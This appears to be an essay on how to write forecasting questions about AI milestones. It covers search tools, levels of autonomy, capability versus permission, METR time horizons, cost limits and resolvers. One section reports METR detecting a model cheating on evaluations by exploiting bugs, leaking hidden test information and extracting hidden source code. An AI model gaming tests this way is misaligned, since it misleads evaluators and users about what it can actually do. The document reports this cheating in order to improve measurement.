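Even if no answers leak, a good score with search may give a misleading picture of a model. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *A Definition of AGI* about AGI, which they define as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They divide cognition into ten abilities, based on tests for people, each worth 10 points. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with none of the 10 points for storing new long-term memories and none of the 4 for recalling facts without inventing any.

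Hendrycks and colleagues call search a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a weakness elsewhere. A model that looks up a fact doesn't have to recall it accurately from its parameters. They argue that search also hides a more serious weakness, the lack of a memory that grows with experience. After a month of processing invoices, the spreadsheet agent can find today's exchange rate online, but not the manager's explanation last Tuesday of why one supplier bills in euros. A developer could save such conversations in a searchable file, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that retrieval can work on private documents. But they don't consider looking up facts a substitute for learning from them. They warn that anyone who mistakes these workarounds for general ability may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

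One reply is that people are judged with their tools too. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet is still considered competent, and patients would rather a doctor look up an unfamiliar dose than guess. If software with a search engine does the accountant's work equally well, it seems odd to mark it down for poor recall.

The reply works well against the complaint about recall, at least when the forecast is about work, but it is weaker on memory. A doctor who consults a reference book still relies on her own memory to recall last week's patients and improve with practice. Examiners also use closed-book exams when they want to know what people have learned. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know the same about AI, and they say their score doesn't directly predict automation. A forecast about AGI in their sense should therefore use results without search, while a forecast about accountants' jobs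 should allow it. When a question compares AI with people, both should have the same tools, or the question should at least state the difference.

### When the internet brings people back in

The working definition allows internet access and forbids human input, but people wrote most of the internet. If reading their work counted as human input, no system with a search engine could qualify. Carlini plainly didn't intend that, since his definition includes LLMs that use the internet. The difficulty is deciding what to allow between reading a page of background facts and having a person do the task.

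It is hard to say whether an agent that finds a person's finished answer online has had human help. The person who wrote the Chegg page did so before the test and never dealt with the agent, so in one sense nobody helped, but a person still produced the answer.

Market prices are a less obvious example, since each one combines the forecasts of many people. On BLF's market questions, the prices alone scored 81.5 on the Brier Index. The agent scored 77.1 without them, and the full system, which receives them, scored 85.2. The AI system therefore forecast better than the market only when it could read the market's forecast first. Alur and colleagues avoided this problem in their search tests by blocking the market sites.

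An agent with internet access may also be able to write to people. If it gets stuck on a Latin inscription, it might post a photograph on a forum and receive a translation from a classicist an hour later. This is human input on almost any reading, because the classicist did part of the task while the system was working on it. An old forum post with the same translation would be only a finished answer. (What else counts as human input, such as instructions and corrections from the user, is a separate problem.)

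A question writer can deal with finished answers and requests for help in a few sentences of the resolution criteria. For a question about a benchmark, they might read:

> The system may run code and read any public web page. It may not ask a person for help, whether by message, public post or payment. An answer counts as wrong if the system opened a page that contained both the test question and its answer. The resolver must be able to inspect the log of searches, page visits and messages.

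The third sentence doesn't ban pages that contain only the question, but such pages don't seem to help much. On MedMCQA, Tongyi DeepResearch got 62% of questions right when it had found the question's wording without the answer, compared with 87% overall, although the questions it found this way may have been harder than average.

Other questions need different rules. If the question is whether software will take over invoice processing, the agent should be allowed to use finished answers, because an employer would be pleased if it found last year's correct totals. The agent may also have to e-mail a supplier about a missing price. The rule could permit messages that a human clerk would send in the same job, but not asking someone else to do the work. For a forecasting contest, the writer should specify whether the system may see market prices or other people's forecasts, and set a date after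 which it may not read anything new.

These rules depend on logs, which companies may not publish. Private test questions reduce the need for logs because their answers shouldn't be online, but they don't show whether the system asked anyone for help. The criteria should therefore also state what happens if the resolver can't see a log. For example, the result could be excluded until an independent tester has repeated it.

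## What "without human input" can mean

Strangers on an internet forum are an unusual source of human input. Most of it comes from the people who build and use the system. Suppose an online shop calculates sales tax on the full price of an order even when the customer has a discount code. A $100 order with 10% off and 8% tax costs $98.00 when it should cost $97.20. The shop gives the repair to an agent, and people can contribute to it at seven points:

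- building and training: engineers trained the model, partly on code that other people wrote;
- choosing the goal: the shop's owner decides that the error is worth fixing;
- writing the prompt: an engineer tells the agent what to do;
- approving actions: the agent asks whether it may change a file, and the engineer clicks "yes";
- correcting midway: she sees the agent editing the shipping code and redirects it;
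- choosing among outputs: the agent writes ten versions of the repair and she picks one that works;
- checking the result: she tests the repair before customers use it.

A ban on all seven would exclude every existing system, because, as the OECD's *What is AI?* explains, the objectives and development of an AI system can always be traced back to a human. But a rule that banned none of them wouldn't exclude even a pocket calculator. An accountant could choose every sum, type it in, catch the mistakes and copy the answers onto a tax return, and the calculator would still count as having "completed" the return.

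The rule therefore has to allow some human contributions and forbid others, and the choice can greatly affect the result. A prompt that says "fix the tax error" leaves the agent to find the fault, while "subtract the discount before calculating the tax" gives it the solution. Choosing among outputs can help even more. Suppose each repair the agent writes has an independent 30% chance of working. If it writes ten and an engineer picks a working one whenever there is one, the agent will appear to succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

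### Three readings

Three readings of "without human input" are workable: task-level, project-level and open-ended autonomy. The names are labels of convenience, not standard terms.

Task-level autonomy means that once someone sets a task, nobody contributes anything until the system delivers the result. For example, the engineer passes on a customer's complaint about the tax. The agent places a test order to reproduce the error, finds and changes the faulty line, runs the shop's automatic tests and submits one repair. The engineer may check the repair afterwards, but if she has to rewrite part of it, the agent hasn't done the task by itself.

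Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, similarly defines an agent as autonomous with respect to a task if it can turn the request into a series of actions that fulfils it, without the user's intervention. A thermostat meets this definition when someone asks it to keep a room at 21°C. Molina distinguishes such simple cases by the gap between the request and the actions it requires. The thermostat only has to compare two temperatures and switch the heater on or off, while the repair agent has to work out many steps from a short complaint. Since a system can also do easy tasks without human input, a forecasting question has to specify the task as well as forbid human input.

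Project-level autonomy means that people set a goal, but don't choose the tasks, do them or check them. The shop's owner might ask the system to keep the checkout working for the next three months. The system would have to notice the tax error in the sales records, decide that it was more urgent than a slow-loading page, repair it, release the repair and confirm that later customers paid the right amount. No engineer would review any of this. (A resolver can still examine the outcome, as long as the findings don't go back to the system while it is working.)

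Open-ended autonomy means that a system operates indefinitely without people setting its goals, supervising it or supporting it. Such a system would have opened the shop without being asked, fixed the tax error because overcharging drove customers away, and kept its own servers powered and repaired without human staff.

Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, describes an extreme case in which a "completely self-sufficient AI population" could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died suddenly. These AI systems would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz and make new chips. Cotra thinks current systems clearly can't do this.

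| Human contribution | Task-level | Project-level | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and training the original system | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Choosing the goal | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Setting each task | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Approving, correcting or choosing among outputs | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Checking finished work | Allowed after delivery | Not allowed | Not allowed |

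The working definition fits task-level autonomy best. In his questions, Carlini specifies a task, such as a programming contest, and asks whether a system can do it. Requiring project-level autonomy would exclude a system that could solve every contest problem but needed a person to give it the problems.

LEAP's question on general AI progress uses more than one reading of "without human input". Murphy and colleagues gave panelists three scenarios for the end of 2030. The "rapid progress" scenario describes project-level autonomy, in which people mostly set the high-level vision and can leave daily execution to AI. In the "moderate progress" scenario, AI can draft a 100,000-word novel that a mainstream publisher would release after "typical levels of editing by a human publisher". The AI writes the draft itself, and an editor may then help as much as she would help a human novelist. The editing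 clause would have settled most of Ana and Ben's disagreement about the translated novel.

### Legal definitions and OpenAI's charter

Legal definitions of an AI system also mention autonomy but require very little of it. The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and the OECD's definition is similar. Neither states a minimum level. The OECD removed the words "operate with varying levels" from its own text because they could suggest a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

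The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the Act requires a system to have "some degree of independence" from human involvement, which excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that depends on a person for its inputs still qualifies if it generates the output itself, without a person controlling or exactly specifying it.

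A pocket calculator seems to pass this part of the test, because the person who types in a sum doesn't specify the answer. But it fails another part, which requires an AI system to "infer" how to produce its outputs, for example by learning from data. The European Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheet software on this ground, since the software only follows rules that people wrote, and the same reasoning excludes a calculator.

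A low threshold makes sense in a law that has to cover everything from spam filters to self-driving cars. It is of little use to a forecaster, because a chatbot counts as an AI system under the Act even if its user corrects every line it writes.

OpenAI's charter, which METR's *AGI* quotes, sounds more demanding. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify how autonomous "highly" is, but the comparison with human workers gives some guidance. Employees usually have a manager who sets their goals, so a system could presumably meet the definition without open-ended autonomy. Task-level autonomy alone would probably fall short, because much valuable work consists of deciding what to do next. METR's own definition leaves out "highly autonomous" and requires AI to automate most non-physical work at an expert level,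 including "complex, months-long projects", since a resolver can measure a project's length more easily than a system's degree of autonomy.

People have already disagreed over whether a model meets OpenAI's wording. According to Planned Obsolescence, the writer Dean Ball claimed around the start of 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 did. Cotra disagreed, and gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of useful work the model couldn't yet do. That is a project in which the manager has to keep deciding what to stock and how much to charge. Someone who judged the model only on separate, well-defined tasks could more easily conclude that it met OpenAI's wording.

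### Why driving has a testable line

Other definitions grade autonomy on a scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to one by Sheridan and Verplank, who distinguished ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best known today is the SAE scale for driving.

The SAE scale runs from Level 0, with no driving automation, to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering or speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and a person must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car, the minimum for LEAP's ride-hailing question, needs no human intervention within its stated conditions. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, though it may still stop for a flood or a white-out snowstorm.

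When the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that question in 2025, Waymo was the only company offering rides at Level 4 or above in the United States. Waymo reported about 250,000 paid rides a week, or roughly 36,000 a day, and the institute estimated that Americans took about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, so the driverless share was about 0.27%. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert expected that share to reach 20% by 2030. Anyone who also counted Level 2 cars, whose drivers supervise the steering, would have been forecasting a very different number.

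Level 4 is testable for three reasons. The job has a clear start and finish, because the passenger gives a destination and the car either reaches it or doesn't. An intervention is a visible event, such as a person taking the wheel. And the company states the driving conditions in advance. Molina calls these the car's "operational design domain", a set of limits on things like location, weather and traffic. A car that drives only in Phoenix on dry days can therefore reach Level 4 whether or not it could drive in Boston in January. A resolver still has to know how the scale treats borderline help, such as a remote worker telling a stuck car which side of a parked lorry to pass.

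A similar line for office work would need the same three parts. For software repair, the stated conditions could be errors in online shops up to a certain size, with access to the code, the bug report and a test version of the shop. The job would start when the agent receives the report and end when it submits a single repair. An intervention would be any message, edit, approval, restart or choice by a person in between. The agent could ask the customer which discount code she used without that counting as an intervention, just as the invoice agent could e-mail a supplier about a missing price.

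Interventions are harder to see in an office than in a car. An engineer might read a draft repair, notice a mistake and mention it in the next prompt, and the company might report the result as the agent's work. The resolver's log therefore has to include everything people sent to the system. A question can then also specify a rate, such as no more than one intervention per 100 repairs. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists the human intervention rate among the measures of an agent's safety, but that rate would suit a forecast of autonomy too.

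### Scales for AI agents

Researchers have also written scales for AI in general. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades autonomy by the role the AI plays. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, grades it by the role left to the user.

| Level | Role of the AI in "Levels of AGI" | Role of the user in Feng and colleagues' scale |
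|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Agent | Observer |

The same words mean different things in the two columns. In "Levels of AGI", an AI "consultant" makes a substantial contribution, but only when a person calls on it. In the other column, the user is the "consultant", and the agent leads the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences. A forecast about "consultant-level AI" would be ambiguous unless it named the scale.

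In the tax repair, the engineer's role shrinks as the level rises. At Level 1 she directs the work and the agent carries out her commands. At Level 2 they plan and edit together, and she can take over at any time. At Level 3 the agent leads but might ask her whether the shop should refund customers who were overcharged. At Level 4 the agent involves her only when it gets stuck or is about to do something risky, such as releasing the repair to the live shop. At Level 5 it releases the repair itself, and she can only read its activity log or press an emergency off switch.

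A Level 5 agent satisfies the task-level reading, as does a Level 4 agent on any job it finishes without having to ask the user anything. But the level doesn't determine how difficult or varied the work is, which leads to conflicting statements about what exists. Feng and colleagues placed two systems at Level 5 in 2025: Voyager, which plays the video game *Minecraft*, and The AI Scientist, which carries out and writes up machine-learning research. Lassiter and Bent wrote in 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation. Both statements can be true if an agent can run without its user in a narrow setting without being fully autonomous in a wider one. The answer to a question such as "Will a Level 5 agent exist by 2030?" could therefore already be yes when forecasters receive it.

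Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which Lassiter and Bent also describe, deals with this better because it adapts the SAE levels. At Level 4, a system does all its tasks independently in certain circumstances, and people oversee it in others. At Level 5, it needs no oversight. A question writer who used Level 4 would still have to name the tasks and circumstances, just as Waymo has to name the cities where it operates.

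### Ability and permission

A serious objection to using any of these scales to forecast what AI will be able to do is that a system's level can change even when its software does not. Suppose the repair agent is capable of releasing its own work, but the shop requires an engineer to approve every release. The agent operates at Feng and colleagues' Level 4. If the owner drops the requirement, it moves to Level 5. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), Feng and colleagues accept this and treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, not a property of the agent's capability. "Levels of AGI" connects the two more closely, with higher levels of autonomy becoming possible as capabilities improve.

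Two real cases come from ExxonMobil. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates the company's AI systems twice, once for what they can do (C1 to C5) and once for what the company allows them to do (A1 to A5). The capability rating sets an upper limit on permission, and the company decides how much to grant within that limit.

When asked to "find and fix data gaps", the first system locates a gap in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and starts a job to fill it. The researchers rate it C4, which means it can plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal. The company runs it at A3, with a person watching the results and approving consequential actions, because a badly run job could corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. The researchers rate it C3, so it could carry out tasks under supervision,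 but at A2 it may only give advice. If it chose the wrong size of equipment, nobody could undo the mistake once the equipment was down the well.

The company could move the first system from A2 to A3, or back, without reassessing its capability. A forecaster who measured AI progress by how often people approved the system's actions would record progress or decline each time the company changed its rules.

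Ability and permission aren't fully independent, though the objection is right about approvals. A more reliable system is less risky to leave alone, so companies have more reason to let it act without approval. In the data system, Zheng and colleagues limit each component to about three or four steps of reasoning because LLMs become less reliable over longer chains. Part of the reason to supervise the system is therefore that it might fail. The C4 rating is also the researchers' judgment based on how the system works, not a measured success rate. As long as a person approves the system's important actions, the company can't learn from ordinary use how well it would do alone.

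A forecast of capability should therefore rely on a test in which the agent gets every permission it requests. For the tax error, the tester can give the agent a copy of the shop with no real customers and have software approve each request. If the repair works, the agent has task-level autonomy on that job, even if no shop would yet let it release its own code.

Records from supervised use can help where no such test exists, if the resolver counts refusals. Suppose an engineer supervises an agent on 100 repairs. In 70 she approves every request and the repair works, in 20 she refuses something, and in the other 10 she approves everything but the repair fails. Her approvals changed nothing in the first 70, so the agent would have succeeded in at least 70% of the repairs without her. A company that left out the 20 refusals would report 70 successes out of 80, or 87.5%, even though each refusal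 may have prevented a failure.

LEAP has questions about both what AI can do and how much people use it. In the question on general AI progress, Murphy and colleagues told panelists to consider capabilities and not adoption, because regulation or social norms could keep people from using AI for everything it can do. The ride-hailing question measures adoption, so if a large city banned driverless taxis, their share of trips would fall even though the cars were as good as before. The expert median of 20% by 2030 therefore partly reflects what experts expect regulators and taxi companies to do.

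How much this matters depends on how soon people let AI do the work it is able to do. Cotra's milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, also depends on deployment, because people might keep running power stations themselves even if AI could do it. In Planned Obsolescence, she counts this dependence as an advantage of the milestone. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay them by more than a couple of years. That is plausible for companies that already write much of their software with AI, but an oil company has good reason to wait longer, because it can't retrieve the wrong equipment once it is in a well.

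## Reliability, cost and who decides that a milestone was met

Suppose the repair agent has every permission it requests and nobody helps it. It fixes the tax error in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt costs $500 in computing. Someone could fairly say that an AI system can now do the job, since one has done it without human input, but the shop's owner would disagree. To settle this, a forecasting question needs to specify a success rate, a cost limit and who judges whether a repair works.

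### From success rates to time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. By early 2026, METR was using about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the others, it relied on estimates. A model in a scaffold attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

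METR fits a curve to these results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit finds two numbers for each model: h, which is the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

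In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was a little over an hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6, since 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 1.2 hours. On the same curve, the model has a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

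Whether Opus 4.6 could do eight-hour software tasks therefore depends on the success rate required. METR estimated that it could do them at a 50% success rate, but it was far from doing so at 80%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists that spring when a model would reach 80% on tasks of that length, the median expert gave even odds of its happening by 2030.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that a model always completes half of them, or that it completes each one on half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that actual performance falls between these two cases. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would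 not help an engineer whose repair is among the tasks it always fails.

The horizons are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show where its ability ended. The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

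*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

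The trend in time horizons is more stable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts. A question about the doubling time is therefore safer than one about whether a particular model's horizon has passed eight hours, unless the model is far above or below that threshold.

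### Counting cheating attempts

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

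METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving the attempts out gives about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these measurements robust, and it regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks. Still, a question such as "Will a model reach a 24-hour horizon by July 2026?" would resolve as no under METR's usual rule and as yes under either alternative.

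For forecasts about work, METR's usual rule is the best of the three. If the repair agent finds the shop's hidden tests and writes code that satisfies only those, customers still pay the wrong tax. The rule can underrate a model, because one that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. But a model probably cheats most on tasks it finds hard, so leaving those attempts out would overrate it. In Sol's case, leaving them out also left no attempts at several of the most informative long tasks. A forecast about computer security is different, since the forecaster may want to know whether the model can find and exploit a flaw.

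METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a question writer should require the instructions to state what is off limits. To detect cheating, METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people then review them. Even a score from automatic tests therefore depends partly on human judgment.

### What a success may cost

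Spending more on an agent can often raise its success rate. Suppose an engineer earns $60 an hour and takes three hours over a typical repair, which costs $180. Each run of the agent costs $30 and has an independent 30% chance of producing a working repair. Automatic tests identify any working repair, so no person has to choose between the results. Six runs cost $180 and have an 88% chance of producing at least one working repair (1 − 0.7⁶). Nine runs raise that chance to 96% but cost $270, which is more than the engineer's work would cost.

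If the agent instead makes its attempts one after another and stops when a repair works, a limit of nine attempts gives the same 96% at an average cost of about $96. A cost limit of $180 then excludes the agent if it applies to every repair, but not if it applies to the average. The calculation is also too favorable to the agent because it assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, and GPT-5's results show that they aren't. On a task where the model always fails, nine attempts cost $270 and produce no repair.

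In LEAP's question on general AI progress, panelists compare three scenarios for 2030. A capability counts only if an AI system can do it "inexpensively" and "reliably", according to the rule Bouchard (2025) quotes in full in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. "Inexpensively" means "with a computational cost not exceeding the salary of an appropriate 2025 human professional" attempting the task for the same amount of time. "Reliably" depends on the context, but typically means "as reliably as, or more reliably than, a human or humans" who did the same task professionally in 2025.

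The cost rule is ambiguous when an agent and a person take different amounts of time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If the repair agent takes 20 minutes, "the same amount of time" could mean the engineer's three hours, which allows $180, or the agent's 20 minutes, which allows $20. A run that costs $30 passes only on the first reading. Question writers also choose how high to set the cap, and LEAP's later question about AGI allows five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

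Comparing an AI system's reliability with that of professionals lets the standard vary by task, which a fixed percentage doesn't. An 80% success rate would be impressive in research mathematics but alarming in a pharmacy. However, the resolver must then find out how often professionals succeed, and for most tasks nobody has measured that. Using professionals' reliability in 2025 as the baseline at least prevents the standard from rising as people start to work with better AI.

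### Settling a question from published data

Someone has to apply these limits, which is simplest when the question depends on a published figure. For a question about METR's 80% horizons, the resolver can look up the number without judging whether AI has become good at software.

But the publisher can change how it calculates the number. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had horizons under the old set. In March, it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR also measures only some models, and a question about when a model first reaches some horizon can't resolve on a model METR hasn't tested. Months after it published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, its list still had none for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

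METR changed the test again in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks should help measure models that were too capable for the old set. However, a forecaster who answered a question in the spring was predicting results on the old tasks.

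*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits how well the public evidence supports dated forecasts. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones from trends, but found that the records didn't fit together well enough. The audit covers 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight), 12 benchmark versions, and 144 dated events up to 12 August 2026, such as releases, test results and corrections. Costa checked which measurements existed for the same systems, whether old and new versions of a test gave comparable scores, and how many independent sources there were.

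Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of the computing used in training and a METR 50% horizon, so a forecaster who wants to predict horizons from computing power has seven data points. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no computing estimate, and none of the open-weight systems had a horizon. Costa also compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its original and its larger set of tasks. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the original set, it was on average about 2.3 times the other's on the larger set. A forecaster can't simply join the two series, because the larger set widens the differences between models.

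Of 71 quantitative results in the record, 52 (73%) came from METR. That share is high partly because Costa chose systems for an analysis that needed METR's horizons. The 52 results also seem to be two figures, one at 50% and one at 80%, for each of 26 models. The record shows that many results can come from one set of tasks with one set of flaws, but not that METR dominates AI testing in general.

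Costa concludes that forecasting remains possible if each forecast specifies its measuring system. He wants forecasters to report details including the benchmark's version, the exact model and scaffold, the tools, the computing budget and the judge. A resolver needs much the same details.

Even a perfectly reported benchmark measures performance only on its own tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. A forecast question about office work would not reflect this difference if it were resolved using METR's page.

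Sometimes the data needed to resolve a question never appear. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents write forecasting questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rejected any question that seemed ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve, which left 1,499 of 14,073. Months later, a human expert resolved a random 100 of these and found that three had to be annulled because of problems with their data sources. A government shutdown had stopped one source from publishing, and the other two had never published the required figure.

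From those three cases, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The comparison is weak because the 95% interval for their rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. Their questions also had to resolve within about three months, whereas a question about AI in 2030 leaves years for a source to disappear or a term to change its meaning. In a separate check, forecasters rated 149 of the questions and judged that 12 probably couldn't be resolved because they were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. All 12 had passed the automatic filters.

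LLM agents also resolved the questions. On the 100 questions the expert checked, they gave two wrong answers and missed two of the three annulments. The main Gemini 3 Pro agents tended to rely on search extracts without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. On their own, they would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. LLM resolvers may be accurate enough for simple events, but a question about an AI milestone needs a resolver who will notice when the evidence doesn't meet the criteria.

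### Expert judges and panel votes

Some tasks can't be checked automatically. In one such task, from METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's own researchers marked the results. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. They were well placed to judge because they design evaluations for a living.

Appointed experts can read a transcript, spot a trick and handle cases that the question writer didn't foresee. They are also slow and may disagree. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, and most of the questions were about public events. Forecasters also have to guess how strict the judges will be. A question writer can reduce the guesswork by naming the judges in advance, requiring a majority vote and hiding which entries came from people and which from AI.

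LEAP sometimes uses the later opinion of its own panel instead. In the scenario question, panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. No statistical office measures this, so the vote gives the institute a result to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that the method separates a forecaster's own views from those of the group. For example, a stubborn panelist might always call progress rapid but still predict accurately what his colleagues will say.

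The vote may be far from unanimous, though, since people already disagree about what AI can do now. The slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that can handle about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs. Bouchard considers this far too ambitious for a slow-progress scenario. One of the report's authors replied that other people thought the scenario had already happened.

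The scenario question also caused a mistake in the report. In the original version, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the world most closely mirroring the rapid scenario, but the panelists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to receive 55% of the vote could easily have a 90% chance of winning.

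titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, showed that the report had confused three questions. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress.

- Asked for the probability of rapid progress, she answers 23%.
- Asked for the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, she has to allow for mistakes. In titotal's example, the chance that the panel picks "rapid" is 90% if progress really is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Her answer is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.
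- Asked what share of panelists will choose "rapid", she has to average over possible votes. If she expects 80% of them to choose it when progress is rapid and 15% when it isn't, her best answer is 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 15%, or about 30%.

Averaging is right in the third case because the institute scores answers by squared error. The three answers match only if she is sure that every panelist will choose the correct scenario. LEAP asked the third question, but a footnote in the report described the second, and the main text presented the results as answers to the first.

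Within about three weeks of publication, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the problem didn't much affect the report's results, since each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. That is a fair defence of the report as a whole, but the 23% figure is still doubtful. The corrected wording matches the question the institute asked, but panelists may have answered a different one. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

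titotal's remedy is to ask panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, and then to add questions about the panel's votes that the institute can score. This would take more of the panelists' time, but readers would learn what experts believe and the institute could still check how well they predict.

### A definition with every part filled in

For software repair, a complete question might be "Will an AI system pass the following test in December 2030?"

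| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | Any combination of models and software may enter. The developer fixes it before the test and gives the judges a list of its models, scaffold and settings. The judges choose three entrants, and each takes the test once. |
| Tools | The system may run code, use a calculator and read public web pages. It may not ask a person for help. |
| Human input | A person supplies the bug report, the code and a test copy of the shop. After that, nobody may send a message, edit, approve, restart or choose anything until the system submits one repair. Software grants every permission within the test copy. |
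| Success rate | The system must repair at least 160 of 200 unpublished faults. Each fault takes an experienced engineer who is new to the code two to four hours, with an average of three. A repair succeeds if it removes the fault and breaks nothing else. Cheating, including the use of a published answer, counts as failure. |
| Cost | All computing and tool charges for the 200 faults, including failed attempts, may total no more than $36,000 in 2025 dollars. |
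| Judge | Three software engineers, named when the question opens and with no financial interest in any entrant, inspect the repairs and full logs and decide by majority. An entrant that withholds its logs fails. If the test doesn't take place, the platform annuls the question. |

The cost limit is what engineers would earn for the same work at $60 an hour. It applies to the whole test, so a difficult fault may cost more if easy ones cost less. The platform annuls the question if nobody runs the test, because a "no" would reflect a lack of funding or interest rather than ability.

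The success rule gives a count as well as a percentage because luck affects the result. If each repair is independent, a system with a true success rate of 78% still has about a 28% chance of making the required 160 repairs. With three such entrants, also independent of each other, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. If companies could enter as often as they liked, a "yes" would be likely even if no system could consistently repair 80% of such faults.

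## Whether current language models with tools qualify

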